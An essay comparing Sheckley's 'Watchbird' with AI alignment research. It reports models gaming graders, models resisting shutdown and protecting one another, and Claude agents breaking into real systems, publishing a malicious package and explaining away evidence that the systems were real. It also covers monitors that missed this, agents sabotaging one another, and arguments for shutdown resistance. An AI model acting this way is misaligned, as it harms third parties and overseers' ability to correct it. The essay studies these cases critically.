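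A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Tests of coding style showed a similar upward trend, but the models' preference between users, leadership and a fictional EU regulation changed comparatively little. The trend was therefore specific to the grader and didn't reflect a general readiness to obey authorities.

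These results support the distinction between understanding a goal and adopting it. The late model had learned what its developers wanted, and its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict, but it did what it thought would score well. A watchbird goes wrong differently, because it doesn't know that people reject its definition and has no grader to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, warns that the tendency may be hard to train away. A model that seeks a grader's approval can look the same as one that shares the developers' aims while the grader is watching. The watchbirds' mistakes, by contrast, were visible as soon as one of them stunned a slaughterhouse worker.

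### Are literal-genie stories misleading?

If today's systems can understand a wish and still not adopt it, stories about badly worded wishes may teach the wrong lesson. Readers argued about this in the comments on *AI Fables*, a 2023 LessWrong post by the user Bard. Bard recommends tales of djinni and golems for showing that a machine can do exactly what people tell it to without doing what they want. Bard also asks for fables about inner misalignment, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its makers were training it towards.

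One commenter, who had written literal-genie stories before deep learning became dominant in AI, now advised against writing them. In such stories, people can give a superintelligence a particular order and it keeps following that order. The commenter thought that nobody knows how to give an AI preferences that will last as it becomes smarter, so the stories focus on a situation people have no way of reaching. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the stories show why it matters to get a wish right and that people may yet learn how to give AI particular goals.

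"Watchbird" is only partly open to this criticism. The machines learn, and their learning takes them well beyond the engineers' wording, so the story is about more than a badly phrased order. But they are trying to prevent murder throughout, and only their idea of what counts as murder changes. Sheckley assumes that engineers can install a purpose and that it will last, which is what the first commenter doubts.

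Schneier and Raghavan defend the old stories with recent cases. In one, an AI agent ran into trouble during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In another, an agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. They also say that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. The cases don't establish that, because an agent might have understood the context and acted against it anyway. The coefficient would measure the drift either way, but the experiments by Højmark and colleagues help distinguish the two explanations.

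### Teaching reasons as well as rules

Macintyre's restricting circuit would have given the watchbirds a list of exceptions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from lists in the constitution it uses for training. An earlier version listed standalone principles. The new one, introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

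In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) used older Claude models to test how well such training carries over to different situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

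Training on cases like the test is the closest of these methods to Macintyre's circuit. A watchbird with a list of exceptions would leave fishermen alone, but the list wouldn't cover Jackson's car unless someone had thought of cars. Gelsen was right to ask for the "why" as well as the "what". He was probably too strict in thinking that people must know exactly what murder is before they can improve the machine, since the Claude models behaved better without a complete definition of good conduct.

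## Does the story show why machines escape control?

A badly defined goal does less harm if people can switch the machine off once they notice the mistake. In "Watchbird", people notice within weeks and still can't stop the machines, so the story is about losing control of machines as well as defining their goals badly.

### Why the watchbirds resist shutdown

The usual argument that an AI might resist shutdown doesn't depend on a flaw in its goal. Steve Omohundro made it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, and Thorstad (2026) sets it out in steps in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. For many goals and many situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist. Such agents are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation, which includes avoiding shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, describes the argument as covering almost any objective.

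The watchbirds reach the same result for a different reason. They have classed themselves as living organisms, so they protect themselves as they would protect other organisms, not as a means to another goal.

Sheckley's plot has several signs of this. Monroe switches off about a quarter of its machines, apparently without a fight, although watchbirds can't prevent murders while they are off and so had an instrumental reason to resist from their first day. The watchbirds also stop people from switching off cars and radios, even though cars and radios do nothing to prevent murder. They make no effort to find spare parts, although they will fail within a year without repairs, because they respond to acts of violence and not to wear.

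A calculation shows why the difference matters. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or try to stop anyone from pressing it. Let *g* be the chance that someone presses the button if the agent leaves it alone, and *f* the smaller chance if it interferes. If the agent values staying on at *U* and being off at *P*, its expected gain from interfering is (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*). Suppose a watchbird would prevent 50 more murders if left on and none if shut down, and that interfering cuts the chance of shutdown from 90 to 10 per cent. Its expected gain is then 0.8 × 50, or 40 murders prevented.

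In the story, Macintyre could have removed the watchbirds' reason for resisting by adding a line saying that they aren't living organisms. A machine that reasoned as in the calculation would still gain 40 by interfering, because none of the 50 victims has to be a watchbird.

The two reasons also lead to different behaviour when engineers want to replace a watchbird with a better one. If the new model would prevent 60 murders, an old one that aims to prevent as many murders as possible should help with its own shutdown, because interfering would lead to more murders. Sheckley's watchbirds would still strike the engineer, because they respond to each act separately and never permit one murder to prevent others.

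Corrigibility requires much more than an exemption. Thorstad lists four requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible system: it should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or switch it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it evolves. The watchbirds never deceive anyone, but they fail the last requirement badly because what they learn overrides their order to return for checkups.

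Thorstad thinks the instrumental argument needs further assumptions to support fears of catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, and self-preservation could conflict with some of them, such as respect for what people want. A catastrophe would also set back many of the goals an agent might have, which gives it a reason to let people prevent one. Sheckley gives his machines a single purpose that outweighs their order to return, so he assumes the kind of thing Thorstad wants people to defend.

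Current models mostly stop when an authorised person tells them to, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the seven models tested did so in every scenario. Some gave unfinished work as their reason for continuing, which is close to the instrumental reason. Other findings are closer to Sheckley's reason. University of California researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) found that models acted to preserve one another, and suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" as a possible cause. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), an interview with the researcher Thilo Hagendorff, describes AI agents that obstructed a shutdown and spoke of murder. These models may have picked up such attitudes from human writing, whereas the watchbirds work theirs out from a definition.

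### Deployment and oversight

The government could have kept the problem small by trying the watchbirds in one town. The companies have run tests, and the police captain has read some of the results, but nobody at the meeting that opens the story proposes a limited trial. The President wants full service in the shortest possible time, and one manufacturer promises its first machines within the week. Gelsen's secretary calls the reports on the first week of operation "Wonderful". When a watchbird then stuns a slaughterhouse worker, Gelsen's first response is to change the slaughterhouses.

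Nobody monitors the network or can switch it off from one place. Once the damage is obvious, the president of Monroe says the companies don't feel responsible, because this was a government project. The representative assures him that the question needn't concern them now. Gelsen does feel responsible, but he still forwards several dozen lawsuits to the government "with a prayer".

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must find a secret hidden on another machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen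 real systems ran it.

These models, too, did harm for some time before anyone noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. The company found them in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't detected anything. Anthropic conceded that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In August it found the fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

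At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The September assessment partly withdrew that view, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their task recklessly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The watchbirds also explain away a warning when they treat the rising murder count as a reason for stronger shocks.

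A misconfiguration can't explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

But the comparison with "Watchbird" is loose. Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved instances of Claude working alone, while the watchbirds pass every mistake to thousands of others. The Claude models kept to their assigned exercise and didn't enlarge its goal. They were running in tests, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. And the company could stop them, as it did when it halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began.

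Anthropic also behaved differently from the watchbird companies afterwards. It wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and it gave METR, an outside evaluation group, wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's test of new monitors complicates Gelsen's complaint that no one is monitoring the machines. The monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

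### A fable reported as news

Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so other people can check what happened. An AI story that spread in June 2023 had no such record. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference about a simulated drone that had to kill the enemy but also obey orders, including orders not to kill, and that resolved the conflict by killing its operator.

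News outlets widely reported that this had happened in a simulation. The Royal Aeronautical Society then told the news site Motherboard that Hamilton had misspoken, and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, Doctorow (2023) complains that the story got much more attention than the retraction.

The drone fits the instrumental argument better than the watchbirds do, because it kills the operator for getting in the way of its task. But Hamilton's story is no stronger evidence than Sheckley's, even though it came from an official whose job was testing military AI and Sheckley's appeared in a science fiction magazine.

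Doctorow thinks the anecdote appealed to people because it was also a boast. He calls this "criti-hype", the technology critic Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that contains an advertisement. A drone that identifies its operator as the obstacle is dangerous, but it also sounds like a very clever weapon. "Watchbird" does less to advertise its machines. The policeman Celtrics concludes that "Machines are stupid" when he is back in Homicide after they fail.

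### The Hawks and competing machines

The companies build the Hawks as hurriedly as they built the watchbirds, and the representative again wants production under way within the week. They have a better excuse this time, because famine has started. Gelsen's plan to let the watchbirds wear out could have taken a year, and might well have killed more people than the Hawks had killed by the end of the story.

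But the need for speed only justified letting a Hawk hunt without a human pilot. The engineers could have included a way to stop the Hawks afterwards, such as a timer. Macintyre thinks they can still "dope something out". Gelsen points out that the next machine will have to be even more self-sufficient than the Hawk, so each remedy would be harder to control than the one before.

*The Law of Stop* discusses a recent safety proposal by Vincent Conitzer that would give an AI its own shutdown as its main goal and useful work as a secondary one. A weak system can't reach the main goal, so it does the work, while a system strong enough to defeat its containment shuts itself down. The scheme protects people only if developers then stop making stronger AI. It would fail if they acted like Sheckley's manufacturers, who respond to a machine they can't control by building a faster and better armoured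 one.

Some people nevertheless want machines to keep other machines in check. The science fiction writer David Brin (2026), in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, argues that AIs should compete with each other "under well-defined incentives", and calls this the only conceivable route to a soft landing. He thinks modern societies partly tamed predation among people this way. Without such incentives, he expects AI agents to evolve as predators, and he complains that developers are producing wolves instead of breeding dogs.

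Brin cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave three Claude agents the same software project and incompatible instructions, without telling them about each other. Each assumed the others were impeding it on purpose, and they sabotaged one another with self-replicating malware. Anthropic noted that the agents lacked the norms, reputations, signals and means of recourse that people use to coordinate. Brin would add incentives and accountability.

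The Hawks have none of these. A Hawk has no incentive to spare a farmer. It has no restricting circuits, and nobody can hold it accountable. Its only rival is the machine it hunts, so the competition ends when the Hawk wins. The ending of "Watchbird" therefore isn't evidence against Brin's proposal, and it comes close to the future he warns about.

The story does raise a difficulty for him, because somebody has to define the incentives. Macintyre thought the definition of murder was foolproof. Rival machines might expose a bad definition early if they gained by reporting each other's mistakes, but if they all worked from the same bad definition, they would compete to apply it.

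### Judges, teachers and fathers

Gelsen's broadest objection is to handing moral decisions to machines at all. He wants people to use machines, but not as "judges and teachers and fathers", a plea that opens Thaer's article. His objection would stand even if every watchbird did exactly what its makers wanted.

The hired killer Greco is a good test because the watchbird is right about him. He is taking aim when it strikes, and his intended victim walks to his car without noticing. A perfectly aligned watchbird might do the same. Even so, a machine has judged and killed a man for a murder he hadn't yet committed, and no court will review the decision. Sheckley's policemen see part of the problem before the machines have made any mistakes. Celtrics asks whether anyone will arrest a man a watchbird has stopped, and the captain admits he doesn't know how they will work that out.

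A police officer might have shot Greco too, but could have been made to justify it afterwards. Making somebody answer for every shock would meet some of Gelsen's concern. He would still worry about what people become when they rely on a "mechanical god" or an "electronic father" to do what he considers their own job. The president of Monroe's behavior gives that worry some support, since he disowns the project as soon as it fails.

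One manufacturer tells Gelsen that the machines don't decide anything and merely back up what honest people have always decided. Doctorow objects to similar reasoning about software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. He argues that people can recognise discrimination by a bank officer fairly easily but tend to accept an algorithm's output as fact. This supports Gelsen's fear that delegation hides who is responsible. It is weaker support for his whole position, because Doctorow is writing about biased systems and Gelsen's rule would also exclude fair ones.

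At the opening meeting, the government representative replied that innocent people would die while Gelsen's scruples held the watchbirds back. Gelsen opposed only the learning circuits at that stage. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 murders a year, the simpler model would stop about 700, so leaving the circuits out would mean failing to prevent up to 300 murders a year. His later rule might also exclude the simpler model, since that model decides whom to strike too, and then all 1,000 murders could go unprevented.

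Gelsen could reply that the watchbirds ended up increasing homicide by half. That is a good argument against the machines he helped to build, but not against ones that worked. To reject those, he would have to argue that humans should keep the decision even if more people died as a result.
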